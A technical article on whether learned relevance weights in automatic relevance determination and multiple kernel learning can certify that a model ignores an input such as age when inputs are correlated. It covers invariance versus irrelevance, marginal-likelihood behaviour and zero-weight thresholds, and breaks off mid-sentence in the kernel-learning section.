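# Whether automatic relevance determination weights can certify that a trained model ignores an input, when inputs are correlated

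## What it means for a model to ignore an input

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each input to a statistical model its own weight and learns the weights from data. An input that adds little to the fit gets a weight at or near zero, so the predictions barely respond to it. David MacKay devised ARD for neural networks in the early 1990s. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) describes it as the standard way to select inputs in Gaussian process regression, a flexible method for fitting curves and surfaces to data. Multiple kernel learning, a related technique, builds a model as a weighted sum of simpler parts, often one for each input, and can also set some weights to zero.

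People who have to vouch for a model find such zeros attractive. A bank that must show that its credit model does not use a borrower's age could point to a learned weight of zero on age. Whether that weight is enough evidence depends on what "does not use" means, and the question is harder to answer when age is strongly correlated with another input.

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model f that takes two inputs. x₁ is the applicant's age, which the lender has promised not to use, and x₂ is an index of the applicant's postcode. Y is how well the applicant repays. Both inputs are standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and jointly normal, with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1 that is large when older people cluster in certain postcodes. The example works equally well if x₁ is a spurious marker, such as the time of day the application arrived, that tracked repayment in past data and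 may stop doing so.

### Three senses of "ignores"

Output invariance is a property of the function f. It holds for age when changing only the age x₁ on an application never changes the score, whatever the postcode x₂. In symbols, there is a function g such that f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₂) for all x₁ and x₂.

Predictive irrelevance is a property of the data and does not depend on the lender's model. Age (x₁) adds nothing to the prediction of repayment (Y) once the postcode (x₂) is known: E[Y | x₁, x₂] = E[Y | x₂].

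A model has output independence when its score f(x₁, x₂) is statistically independent of x₁, so that old and young applicants have the same distribution of scores. Whether this holds depends on both the model and the population of applicants.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, formally define all three, along with other ways an input can count as irrelevant. They call output invariance the "global functional null". They distinguish predictive irrelevance, which concerns only the average of Y, from full conditional independence. An input that changes the spread of repayment but not its average is irrelevant only in the first, weaker sense. Fairness researchers call output independence "demographic parity".

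In a linear version of the example, repayment follows Y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + noise, and the lender's model is f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The output is invariant to age when b₁ = 0. Age is predictively irrelevant when a₁ = 0, provided ρ is below 1. The output is independent of age when its covariance with age, b₁ + ρb₂, is zero, because zero covariance implies independence for jointly normal variables. Invariance depends only on the model, irrelevance only on the data distribution, and independence on both the model and the correlation. Four cases show that none of the three properties implies another, for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1.

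| How repayment works | Lender's model | Output invariant to age? | Age predictively irrelevant? | Output independent of age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = x₂ + noise | f = x₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Y = x₁ + x₂ + noise | f = x₂ | yes | no | no |
| Y = x₂ + noise | f = x₂ − ρx₁ | no | yes | yes |
| Y = x₁ + x₂ + noise | f = x₂ − ρx₁ | no | no | yes |

Suppose ρ = 0.9. Under the model f = x₂, two neighbours with the same postcode index get the same score whatever their ages. But applicants one standard deviation older than average score 0.9 on average, and applicants one standard deviation younger score −0.9, a gap of 1.8. Under the model f = x₂ − ρx₁, the two age groups have identical score distributions, but two neighbours whose ages differ by two standard deviations get scores 1.8 apart. The lender can cancel the information about age that the postcode carries only by using age as an input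 and subtracting ρ times its value.

That cancellation also occurs outside the linear case. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) consider yes-or-no decisions about two groups. They prove that, among all rules that accept both groups at the same rate, the most accurate one applies a different threshold to each group, so it uses group membership to make decisions that are independent of group membership. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a less deliberate form of cancellation, in which a model favours a group through one input and penalises it through another. The two effects cancel in the overall distribution of predictions, and an audit of outcomes detects neither.

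Any two of the three properties can hold without the third. The top row of the table has invariance and irrelevance without independence, and the third row has irrelevance and independence without invariance. For a linear model with ρ above zero, invariance and independence together require b₁ = b₂ = 0. Such a model gives everybody the same score, and it is possible whether or not age matters for repayment.

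At ρ = 1 the two inputs are copies of each other. Raskutti and colleagues work through the case Y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ with x₁ = x₂. Postcode or age alone predicts repayment perfectly, so each is predictively irrelevant given the other. Yet the function f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ is invariant to neither, since f(0, 0) = 0 while f(2, 0) = 1. No applicant in this population can have the inputs (2, 0), because the two numbers always agree. Output invariance is a strict requirement because it covers combinations of inputs that the data never contain.

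A milder measure leads to the opposite conclusion about the same function. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes scrambling x₁ among people with the same x₂ and recording how much a fixed model's error grows. The increase shows how much the model relies on information in x₁ that x₂ does not provide. When x₁ and x₂ are perfect copies, the scrambling changes nothing, so by this measure the model does not depend on age.

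Copies also mean that there may be no single correct list of relevant inputs. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, define the relevant inputs as the smallest set that predicts Y as well as all the inputs do. They note that when x₁ = x₂ there may be no such set, because {x₁} and {x₂} each suffice but their intersection is empty. They prove that the set does exist when the inputs have positive density everywhere, a condition that jointly normal inputs meet for any ρ below 1. In practice, though, a correlation of 0.99 may be hard to tell from a perfect one with only a few hundred applicants.

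The disagreement also arises with ordinary tools. In one simulation, Raskutti and colleagues generated pairs of nearly identical inputs and made the outcome depend on the average of each pair. The lasso, a linear method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, gave the near-copies coefficients of zero. Permutation importance and two other measures of how a function responds to its inputs gave them high importance. Both results are valid, because the lasso shows which inputs can be left out, while the other measures show which inputs the function uses.

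Raskutti and colleagues prove that invariance and irrelevance are equivalent under strong assumptions, mainly that Y equals f(X) exactly, with no noise, and that the other inputs do not determine x₁. A lender cannot realistically meet the no-noise condition, because applicants with identical inputs repay differently, and f is an estimate from limited data, not the process that generates repayment. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that, in tests with inputs correlated at 0.9, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models sometimes assigned a small positive importance to inputs with no bearing on the target, though far less than to the inputs that mattered. A fitted function can therefore depend on an input that is useless for prediction.

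### How a kernel model makes a prediction

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) writes as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²). It equals 1 for two identical applicants and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a bandwidth γ of 1, applicants one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 and applicants three units apart a similarity of about 0.0001. To qualify as a kernel, a similarity function must produce a positive semidefinite matrix of scores for any set of points, which keeps the equations below solvable.

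Kernel ridge regression turns a kernel into a predictor. Among the functions that the kernel can generate, it picks the one that minimises the average squared error on n past applicants plus a penalty λ‖f‖², which grows as the function gets rougher. The answer has a closed form:

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the past applicants' repayments, K is the n × n matrix of similarities between past applicants, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the similarities between the new applicant x and each past applicant. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities in k(x), with coefficients that do not depend on the new applicant.

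A Gaussian process leads to the same formula. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel gives the covariance of these values, so similar applicants tend to have similar outcomes. The analyst treats the unknown repayment function as a draw from this process, conditions on the past data, and averages the functions that remain plausible. Kanagawa and colleagues show that this average equals the kernel ridge prediction when the prior mean is zero and the assumed noise variance is nλ. The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, which likewise depends on the applicant only through the kernel.

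ARD and its relatives place a relevance weight on each input inside the kernel. For the lender,

k(x, x′) = exp(−β₁²(x₁ − x₁′)² − β₂²(x₂ − x₂′)²).

The weight β₁ sets how strongly a difference in age reduces the similarity of two applicants. Its inverse is, up to a constant, the length-scale of age, which is how far age must change before the fitted function changes appreciably. Ruan and colleagues study kernel ridge regression in this form and choose the weights to minimise its penalised error. In the Gaussian process version that Cai surveys, the analyst chooses the length-scales that make the training data most probable, averaged over all the functions the model allows.

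### Certificates and evidence

A certificate is a demonstration, which others can check, that a particular model has a stated property under stated assumptions. Evidence only makes the property more likely. If an auditor changes the age on 10,000 applications and no score changes, that is evidence of output invariance, perhaps strong evidence, but the model could still respond to age for some combination of inputs the auditor did not try. A proof that age does not enter the model's formula covers every combination.

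Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method targets from the kind a zero result identifies. For many popular methods, the available proof shows that the method returns zero if the model is invariant to an input. Certifying that the model ignores the input requires the converse, that the model is invariant if the method returns zero. The converse fails, for example, when a partial dependence plot is applied to the score f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is age and x₂ is a postcode index that averages to zero across the population. The plot shows the score at each age averaged over the whole population's postcodes, so it is flat, even though age changes the score of everyone whose postcode index is not exactly zero.

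A certificate that a model ignores an input can also be correct without showing that the model is fair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines "fairness through unawareness" as the condition that an algorithm has no protected attribute among its explicit inputs. Anyone can certify that by reading the list of inputs. The Stanford MSE 125 course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this check the easiest to do and the hardest to defend, and gives the example of ZIP codes, which correlate with both race and the outcome. A learned weight of zero on age would put a lender in much the same position as deleting the age column, except that the fitting procedure would have removed age instead of the lender.

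### From a zero weight to a claim about the deployed model

The argument that a zero weight clears a model has four premises.

1. The learned weight on x₁ is zero.
2. A zero weight makes the model's output invariant to x₁.
3. A model whose output is invariant to x₁ does not rely on what x₁ measures.
4. The weights belong to the model that is deployed.

If all four claims hold, the deployed model does not rely on what x₁ measures. The claims are very different in kind, and one can fail without the others.

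Premise 1 can be checked by reading the input's weight, which must be exactly zero. In a demonstration with 120 observations, Cai obtained a length-scale of about 140 for the one inert input and 1.7 for the input that mattered. The inert input's weight, the inverse of its length-scale, was therefore about 0.007. Cai accordingly describes the result of ARD as effective sparsity, not exact sparsity.

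Premise 2 can be proved mathematically, in two steps for the kernel above. When β₁ = 0, the age term disappears from every similarity score, so neither K nor k(x) depends on anyone's age. The prediction depends on the new applicant only through k(x), so changing the applicant's age cannot change the prediction. The proof does not use the correlation ρ, so it holds at ρ = 0.99 as well as at ρ = 0. It also covers pairs of age and postcode that no applicant has.

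Correlation matters for premise 3, which moves from the input to the thing the input measures. The model f = x₂ satisfies premise 2 but still gives older and younger applicants different scores on average, because x₂ is a proxy for age, meaning an input that carries much of the information in another. Location is a standard example of a proxy, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses it to explain why leaving out sensitive attributes is not enough for fairness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* adds that finding every proxy is practically impossible when a model has many inputs. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "rely" means. If it means that the model responds to the recorded value of age, the premise is true by definition, but if it means that the scores carry information about age, the top row of the table is a counterexample.

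Premise 4 concerns the organisation more than the mathematics. If a lender deploys a large neural network or an ensemble of decision trees and fits a kernel model as a surrogate to explain its behaviour, a zero weight is a property of the surrogate, not of the deployed model.

Readers often also conclude from a zero weight that x₁ has no bearing on Y once the other inputs are known. This is predictive irrelevance, and none of the four premises mentions it. Readers usually don't mark this as a separate step, and it is easy to miss because the same words fit both claims. Cai defines an irrelevant input as one in which the unknown function behind the data is constant, but also describes a very large length-scale as making the fitted function constant in that input. In the demonstration, Cai writes that the model has "discovered" that the response does not depend on the inert input, which was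 correct because Cai had generated the data that way. Course notes from the Predictive Science Lab take the step more casually, reporting fitted length-scales of 0.253 and 0.966 for two inputs and concluding that the input with the smaller one is more important. mogp-emulator's *Procedure* is more careful and tells users to validate the fitted model before treating length-scales as measures of importance. Such validation can show that a model predicts well, but not that an input with a small weight was useless, because a model that dropped one of two near-copies would predict just as well.

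Under some assumptions, we can infer that an input is irrelevant from the fact that a model ignores it. Ruan and colleagues prove that, if the relevant inputs are statistically independent of the irrelevant ones and the penalty is small enough, the best possible weights are nonzero on exactly the relevant inputs. If postcode matters to the lender and age does not, any nonzero ρ violates the independence assumption. A lender who says that the data show age to be unimportant for repayment therefore needs an argument about the data. The model's invariance to age is not enough, because in the second row of the table the output is invariant to age even though age affects repayment as strongly as postcode does.

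## How automatic relevance determination learns a weight for each input

David MacKay designed ARD to improve predictions, not to certify models. He explains in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* that in a finite data set, even a useless input correlates slightly with the target by chance. An ordinary neural network that minimises its error on the data therefore gives the input some weight, which makes its predictions on new data worse. The damage grows with the number of useless inputs and shrinks with the amount of data.

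### Origins in neural networks

MacKay's networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit applies a curved function (tanh) to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The usual way to keep the weights w from fitting noise is to add a penalty ½αΣw² to the training error. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the weights with mean zero and variance 1/α. ARD replaces the single α with a separate αₖ for each input k, shared by all the weights from that input to the hidden units. When αₖ is very large, these weights stay close to zero and the input can hardly affect the output.

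Training sets the constants by maximising the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence. The exact calculation is intractable for a neural network, so MacKay approximates the distribution of the weights with a normal distribution around their most probable values. Each update then sets the prior variance 1/αₖ to the sum of the squared weights leaving input k, divided by the number of those weights that the data determine well. If an input's weights are small, its prior variance shrinks, which makes the weights smaller still in the next round.

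MacKay tested the method in a contest that the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. Entrants predicted a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water from hourly records of temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind. MacKay gave the networks moving averages of these records over several time spans, along with codes for the time of day, the time of year and holidays, and optimised 28 constants at once. The entry won by a wide margin in a field of roughly 150, according to Cai.

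ARD's contribution to that success is less clear. When MacKay trained the finished networks further with only three constants, their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data, ARD reduced the typical error by 9% for electricity and 4% for cooling water but increased it by 7% for heating water. MacKay thought ARD may have helped most by guiding the choice of inputs.

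The weights for heating water also show that a low relevance is easy to misinterpret. Current humidity came out as irrelevant, but the model still responded to humidity through the average over the past 72 hours, which came out as relevant.

In a second task, entrants predicted the reading of a sun-tracking light sensor from four fixed sensors. ARD gave low relevance to all time-delayed inputs and to the time of the week, and MacKay then deleted them by hand. The learned constants had made the influence of these inputs small, but only the deletion made the final networks exactly invariant to them.

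MacKay also warned that maximising a probability over many constants at once can give an unrepresentative answer. He considered it safe here because he expected the relevances of the inputs to be roughly independent. That expectation is harder to defend for moving averages of the same temperature record, or for age and postcode in a lender's model.

People soon used ARD to check models as well as to improve them. The Neural Computing Research Group's *Automatic Relevance Determination* describes a project with the aerospace company BAe on validating and verifying neural networks. The network classified regions of images, and the group judged each input's relevance by the variance of the weights leaving it. Colour, size and position ranked as most relevant. The horizontal and vertical coordinates received different weights, which made sense because the camera was nearly level and a region's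 horizontal position should be of little help in classifying it. In this informal check, the group looked for weights that matched common sense rather than for zeros.

Radford Neal developed ARD in parallel with MacKay. Neal drew many samples of the constants from their probability distribution given the data and averaged the predictions, instead of choosing the single best set of constants. As Cai recounts, Neal also proved that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit, if the priors are scaled suitably. In that limit, the constant for each input becomes a length-scale in the kernel. In 1996, Christopher Williams and Carl Rasmussen fitted Gaussian processes with a separate length-scale for each input, the form of ARD that most software now offers.

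### Length-scales and the marginal likelihood

The squared-exponential kernel with ARD is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²/ℓⱼ²)

where ℓⱼ is the length-scale of input j and σ_f² sets the overall size of the function's variation. It matches the lender's kernel above if βⱼ = 1/(√2 ℓⱼ) and σ_f² = 1. Because the exponent is a sum over inputs, the kernel is a product with one factor for each input. As ℓⱼ grows, the factor for input j approaches 1 for every pair of applicants, and the input drops out of the product.

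To choose the length-scales, the analyst asks how probable the observed repayments y are under the model. Before seeing any data, the model treats the n repayments as jointly normal with mean zero and covariance C = K + σ²I, where K holds the similarities between applicants and σ² is the noise variance. The log marginal likelihood is therefore

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures how well the covariance accounts for the data. The second penalizes flexibility. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it assigns less to the one that occurred, and the determinant |C| measures that spread. The penalty arises because the calculation averages over all functions. Cai notes that if the analyst picked the best function and the best length-scales together, nothing would stop the length-scales from shrinking to zero and the function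 from fitting the noise.

An example with two applicants shows how the terms interact. They have the same postcode index but different ages. Let σ_f² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Their similarity might be 0.5 with a short length-scale for age, but it is 1 with an infinite length-scale because age then has no effect. The table gives the log marginal likelihood without its constant term.

| Repayment | Similarity 0.5 (age counts) | Similarity 1 (age ignored) |
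|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 above average | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| One is 1 above average, the other 1 below | −1.65 | −9.22 |

When the applicants repay alike, ignoring age raises the log marginal likelihood by about 0.9. Of this increase, 0.76 comes from the determinant falling from 0.96 to 0.21, and the rest comes from the better fit. When the applicants repay very differently, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 cannot plausibly explain the difference in repayment, so a model that ignores age fits badly.

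With many applicants and several inputs, an optimiser follows the gradient. Let c = C⁻¹y, and let D be the matrix of derivatives of C with respect to ℓⱼ. Its entry for applicants a and b is K_ab (xₐⱼ − x_bⱼ)²/ℓⱼ³. The gradient that Cai derives can then be written as

∂ log p(y)/∂ℓⱼ = ½ cᵀDc − ½ tr(C⁻¹D)

The vector c equals the prediction errors on the training data divided by σ². If an input does not help prediction, its length-scale grows.

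1. The fit term, ½ cᵀDc, adds up the products of the errors of each pair of applicants. Pairs count for more if they are similar overall but differ in input j. If input j matters and the model underuses it, such pairs tend to have errors of opposite sign. The sum is then negative, which pushes ℓⱼ down.
2. If input j does not matter, the errors have no systematic pattern along it. Positive and negative products largely cancel, and the fit term is weak.
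3. The penalty term, −½ tr(C⁻¹D), is never negative. A theorem on determinants, Oppenheim's inequality, implies that lengthening a length-scale in this kernel cannot increase |C|. The penalty therefore pushes ℓⱼ up whatever the data are.
4. With little to oppose it, the penalty wins and ℓⱼ grows. As it grows, the entries of D shrink in proportion to 1/ℓⱼ³, so the push fades and the optimiser eventually stops at a large, finite value.

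In a finite sample, the errors may happen to vary with a useless input, and the fit term may then be strong enough to interrupt this process and hold that input's length-scale at a moderate value.

Cai's demonstration gives a typical result, with length-scales of about 1.7 for the useful input and 140 for the inert one. For two points four units apart in the useful input, the kernel factor is exp(−4²/(2 × 1.7²)) ≈ 0.06, so they count as nearly unrelated. For two points four units apart in the inert input, it is exp(−4²/(2 × 140²)) ≈ 0.9996, so the difference still lowers their similarity, but only by 0.04%. A difference of about 82 units in the inert input lowers the similarity as much as a difference of one unit in the useful one.

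An inert input's weight stays above zero partly because optimisers usually work with the logarithm of each length-scale, which keeps the length-scales positive. A weight of exactly zero would need an infinite logarithm, which no finite number of steps can reach, even if the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the weight shrinks. Deciding to drop an input because its weight is small therefore requires a further rule, such as a threshold.

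The marginal likelihood may also have several local peaks, each with its own pattern of relevant inputs, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Cai recommends standardising the inputs, starting each length-scale near the median distance between data points, and repeating the search from several random starts. If these searches reach very different values of the marginal likelihood, the analyst should treat the reported relevances with caution.

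### When the weight is exactly zero

ARD produces exact zeros in models that are linear in their coefficients, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x), where each φⱼ is a fixed function of the inputs, in the simplest case the input xⱼ itself. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) gives each coefficient wⱼ a normal prior with mean zero and its own variance vⱼ, and learns the variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. Here vⱼ serves as the relevance weight. If vⱼ = 0, the prior forces wⱼ to be zero.

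Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, worked out when this happens. Write φⱼ for the column of values that the function takes on the n training points. The covariance of the data is C = σ²I + Σₘ vₘφₘφₘᵀ. Let C₋ⱼ be the same matrix without the term for j, and define

sⱼ = φⱼᵀ C₋ⱼ⁻¹ φⱼ  and  qⱼ = φⱼᵀ C₋ⱼ⁻¹ y

Faul and Tipping call qⱼ the quality factor, because it measures how well φⱼ helps to explain the data that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. They call sⱼ the sparsity factor, because it measures how much adding φⱼ inflates the covariance and so raises the penalty. With the other variances and the noise variance held fixed, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on vⱼ is

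½ [qⱼ²vⱼ/(1 + vⱼsⱼ) − log(1 + vⱼsⱼ)]

and its slope with respect to vⱼ is

½ (qⱼ² − sⱼ − vⱼsⱼ²)/(1 + vⱼsⱼ)²

If qⱼ² ≤ sⱼ, the slope is negative for every positive vⱼ, so the maximum is at vⱼ = 0 and input j gets exactly zero weight. Otherwise, the slope starts out positive and reaches zero at vⱼ = (qⱼ² − sⱼ)/sⱼ², which is the unique maximum. Both qⱼ and sⱼ depend on the other inputs through C₋ⱼ, so correlation between inputs affects the outcome.

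*A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination* (Wipf and Nagarajan, 2007) gives each estimated coefficient as the product of its prior variance and a second number, so a variance of zero makes the coefficient exactly zero. If the coefficient on φⱼ is zero, φⱼ is the input xⱼ, and no other φ depends on xⱼ, then the fitted function does not change with xⱼ.

That last condition often fails. In Tipping's best-known application, the relevance vector machine, each φⱼ is a kernel centred on one training point. A zero weight removes a training point from the formula, but the remaining kernels still depend on every input. If a lender fits a relevance vector machine and 95% of its weights are zero, those zeros don't show whether the model uses age.

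The exact zeros also depend on the prior. Tipping notes that they appear when the analyst places a flat prior on the logarithm of each variance. More general priors typically leave small, nonzero coefficients, so the analyst again needs a threshold.

### How often the rule keeps a useless input

The rule is equivalent to a z-test with a threshold of 1. Suppose input j is useless and the rest of the model is correct, so that y is normal with mean zero and covariance C₋ⱼ. Then qⱼ is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of y, so it is normal with mean zero and variance φⱼᵀC₋ⱼ⁻¹C₋ⱼC₋ⱼ⁻¹φⱼ, which simplifies to sⱼ. The ratio z = qⱼ/√sⱼ therefore has a standard normal distribution. The useless input keeps a nonzero weight when qⱼ² > sⱼ, or equivalently |z| > 1, which happens about 32% of the time.

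More data do not reduce this rate, because the distribution of z does not depend on n. If a model has ten useless inputs that are uncorrelated with each other and with everything else, about three of them get nonzero weights on average, and the chance that all ten get zero is about 2%. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require |z| > 1.96. The 32% figure assumes a known noise variance and correct values for the other weights, so it is approximate when the model learns all of them from the same data.

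A useless input that ARD keeps usually has a small coefficient. Substituting the best vⱼ into the formula for the coefficient gives the unpenalised estimate multiplied by 1 − 1/z². The coefficient is therefore 31% of that estimate when z = 1.2 and 89% when z = 3. Wipf and Nagarajan point out that, for orthogonal features of length 1, ARD coincides with the non-negative garrote, an older method with this kind of shrinkage.

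The same threshold also removes inputs that matter. Suppose a lender has data on 400 past applicants, the noise standard deviation is 1, and standardised age is the only input. Then s = 400, and the standard error of the age coefficient is 1/√400 = 0.05. If the estimated coefficient is 0.03, then q = 12 and q² = 144, which is below 400, so the model sets the coefficient to exactly zero. If the estimate is 0.08, then q² = 1,024, which is above 400, so the model keeps age but shrinks its coefficient to about 0.049.

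Now suppose that the true coefficient is 0.05, so that age has a small effect on repayment. Across samples, z is centred on 1 and has a 48% probability of falling between −1 and 1, in which case the lender's estimate is exactly zero. With a true coefficient of 0.10, the probability is still 16%. Whenever the estimate is zero, the fitted model is invariant to age, as premise 2 requires, but age is still predictively relevant.

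### How algorithms reach the zero

Whether the software reports an exact zero also depends on the algorithm. A standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), replaces vⱼ in each round with the squared coefficient estimate plus its remaining uncertainty. That sum is positive whenever vⱼ is positive, so the variance approaches zero but never reaches it. For an input with qⱼ = 0, the variance shrinks slowly because each round adds only sⱼ to 1/vⱼ. If sⱼ = 400 and the variance starts at 1, it is still about 0.000025 after 100 rounds. MacKay's update is faster, and when qⱼ² is less than sⱼ, it multiplies the variance by at most qⱼ²/sⱼ in each round. Users of either method commonly delete an input once its variance is small enough.

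Faul and Tipping's formula sets the variance to exactly zero in one step. They also show that updating the inputs one at a time, in any order, raises the marginal likelihood until it reaches a maximum, though not necessarily the only one. The formula works for inputs currently out of the model too, so an input can return if qⱼ² rises above sⱼ after other inputs change. *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models* (Tipping and Faul, 2003) presents an algorithm based on this that adds and deletes functions in sequence.

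An algorithm can also get stuck at zero. Wipf and Nagarajan show that once a variance is zero, neither EM nor MacKay's update can change it, even if a positive value would have a higher marginal likelihood. An auditor who sees a zero from such an algorithm can still conclude that the fitted model is invariant to the input, but not that the zero maximises the marginal likelihood.

Wipf and Nagarajan propose an alternative that avoids the trap. It starts with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of every coefficient equally, and then refits repeatedly with a different penalty on each coefficient. The new penalty for input j is proportional to the square root of φⱼᵀC⁻¹φⱼ, computed from the current fit. Each round yields exact zeros, and the procedure converges to a local optimum or, rarely, a saddle point. They also show that ARD is equivalent to fitting the coefficients directly under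 a penalty that depends on the noise variance and on all the features together. Unless the features are at right angles to each other and of length 1, ARD's result for one input depends on the others.

### Overfitting the evidence

The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting the coefficients by averaging over them, but it does not average over the relevance weights, which the analyst still chooses to fit the data. *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation* (Qi, Minka and colleagues, 2004) shows that choosing the weights this way can overfit.

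In a simple classification problem with two inputs, every line through the origin with a negative slope separates the two classes, so the inputs always agree in sign. A Bayesian classifier without ARD learns the diagonal line, which uses both inputs and leaves a margin on both sides. With ARD, it learns a horizontal line, which ignores one input and passes closer to some of the data. Dropping either input raises the evidence because the simpler classifier still fits the training data perfectly and spreads its probability over fewer possible datasets.

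Qi and colleagues explain why the problem grows with the number of inputs. If each weight could only be on or off, choosing the weights for d inputs would mean choosing one of 2ᵈ subsets, which takes d bits of information from the data. This does little harm when d is small, but can do harm when d is in the thousands. In a simulation with 30 training points and 200 inputs, 10 of which mattered, the evidence kept rising during training while the error on new data fell and then rose. The model ended up with fewer than 10 inputs, so ARD must have dropped some that mattered.

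They found the same pattern in gene-expression data, where each input is the activity of one gene. As an alternative to choosing the classifier with the maximum evidence, they chose the one with the lowest estimated error on left-out cases from those the algorithm produced as it ran. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Data set | Genes available | Selection rule | Genes kept | Test errors |
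|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 7,129 | Maximum evidence | about 3 | 3.86 of 36 |
| Leukaemia | 7,129 | Lowest estimated error | about 514 | 2.80 of 36 |
| Colon cancer | 2,000 | Maximum evidence | about 8 | 2.54 of 12 |
| Colon cancer | 2,000 | Lowest estimated error | about 157 | 1.63 of 12 |

By maximising the evidence, ARD set the weights of more than 99% of the genes to zero in both data sets, but models that kept more genes predicted better. ARD therefore discarded many genes that together carried useful information. The two rules had almost the same error on two other medical data sets with far more patients than measurements, but there ARD was selecting data points, not inputs. The risk of discarding useful inputs is greatest when a model has many more inputs than observations, so it is much smaller for a lender with a dozen inputs and 50,000 applicants.

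### Newer versions

Recent versions of ARD change how the model computes the weights or what it assumes about the noise, and either change can alter which weights reach zero. A fully Bayesian analysis, which Cai traces back to Neal, samples the length-scales instead of optimising them. This gives a range of plausible relevances for each input, which shows how uncertain its relevance is, but under the usual continuous priors none of the sampled values is exactly zero.

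Liu, Saha and Liang (2024), in *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination*, keep the exact zeros. Their model adds together one curve for each input, and each curve has a linear part and a nonlinear part with separate prior variances. They use variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the coefficients with a simpler one that is easy to optimise. The method sets the linear part to exactly zero when its squared z statistic, computed from what the other terms leave unexplained, is at most a tuning constant divided by the noise variance. If the constant equals the noise variance, the rule is |z| ≤ 1, as before. If the constant is four times the noise variance, the rule becomes |z| ≤ 2, and the chance of keeping a useless linear term falls from 32% to about 5%.

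Liu and colleagues choose the constant by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on data held out from the fit. They accept a slightly higher error than the minimum to get more zero weights. On 506 records of Boston house prices, the method gave three of the 13 inputs a weight of exactly zero. One of these, labelled B, is computed from the share of Black residents in each town. Changing B therefore has no effect on the fitted model's predictions, which is what an auditor would like to see. But the zero depends on a constant that the analysts chose for prediction and sparsity, and a small enough constant would have given B a nonzero weight.

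Standard linear ARD assumes that all observations have the same noise variance. A few outliers can inflate this variance, which lowers every z statistic and pushes the weights of weak but real inputs towards zero. In *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026) learn a separate noise variance for each observation together with the feature weights, so observations that the model cannot fit have less influence. On three data sets with 10% of the observations corrupted, the EM version of their method had prediction errors 32% to 70% lower than the version with a single noise variance. The method applies only to models that are linear in their coefficients, which excludes neural networks trained end to end.

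They also found that the weights can depend heavily on the algorithm. When they used several procedures to optimise the same marginal likelihood on a data set about the energy use of buildings, the share of features that effectively carried the relevance was 29% with EM and 7% with MacKay's updates, although the prediction errors were almost equal, at 1.89 and 1.97. The features were random mixtures of all the inputs, so a low weight on one would not have shown that the model ignored any particular input.

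## How multiple kernel learning gives some inputs no weight

Multiple kernel learning (MKL) began as a way to combine different kinds of data about the same cases when nobody knows how much weight each kind should get. Lanckriet, Cristianini and colleagues (2004), in *Learning the Kernel Matrix with Semidefinite Programming*, showed how to learn the mixture of kernels and the classifier together. Researchers still use MKL to combine data. *Integrating gene expression data via weighted multiple kernel ridge regression*, for example, uses it to predict traits of dairy cattle from their genomes and predicted gene activity.

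The analyst chooses M base kernels in advance, and the model uses their weighted sum:

k(x, x′) = η₁k₁(x, x′) + … + η_M k_M(x, x′), with every η_m ≥ 0 and η₁ + … + η_M = 1

For the lender, k₁ might compare applicants only by age and k₂ only by postcode, so η₁ is the relevance weight of age. The weights need a fixed total because raising any of them makes the training data easier to fit. *SpicyMKL* (2009) explains that without a limit they would grow and the model would overfit. The optimisation problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum, as it can with ARD.

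### A penalty on the sum of norms

With a summed kernel, the fitted function is also a sum, f = f₁ + … + f_M, in which base kernel m generates the component f_m. Kernel ridge regression penalises λ‖f‖², and for the weighted sum this penalty becomes

λ (‖f₁‖²/η₁ + … + ‖f_M‖²/η_M)

where ‖f_m‖ measures the size and roughness of component m. A small weight makes a component expensive, and a weight of zero rules it out.

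For given components, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expression in brackets is at least (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_M‖)². It reaches that minimum when

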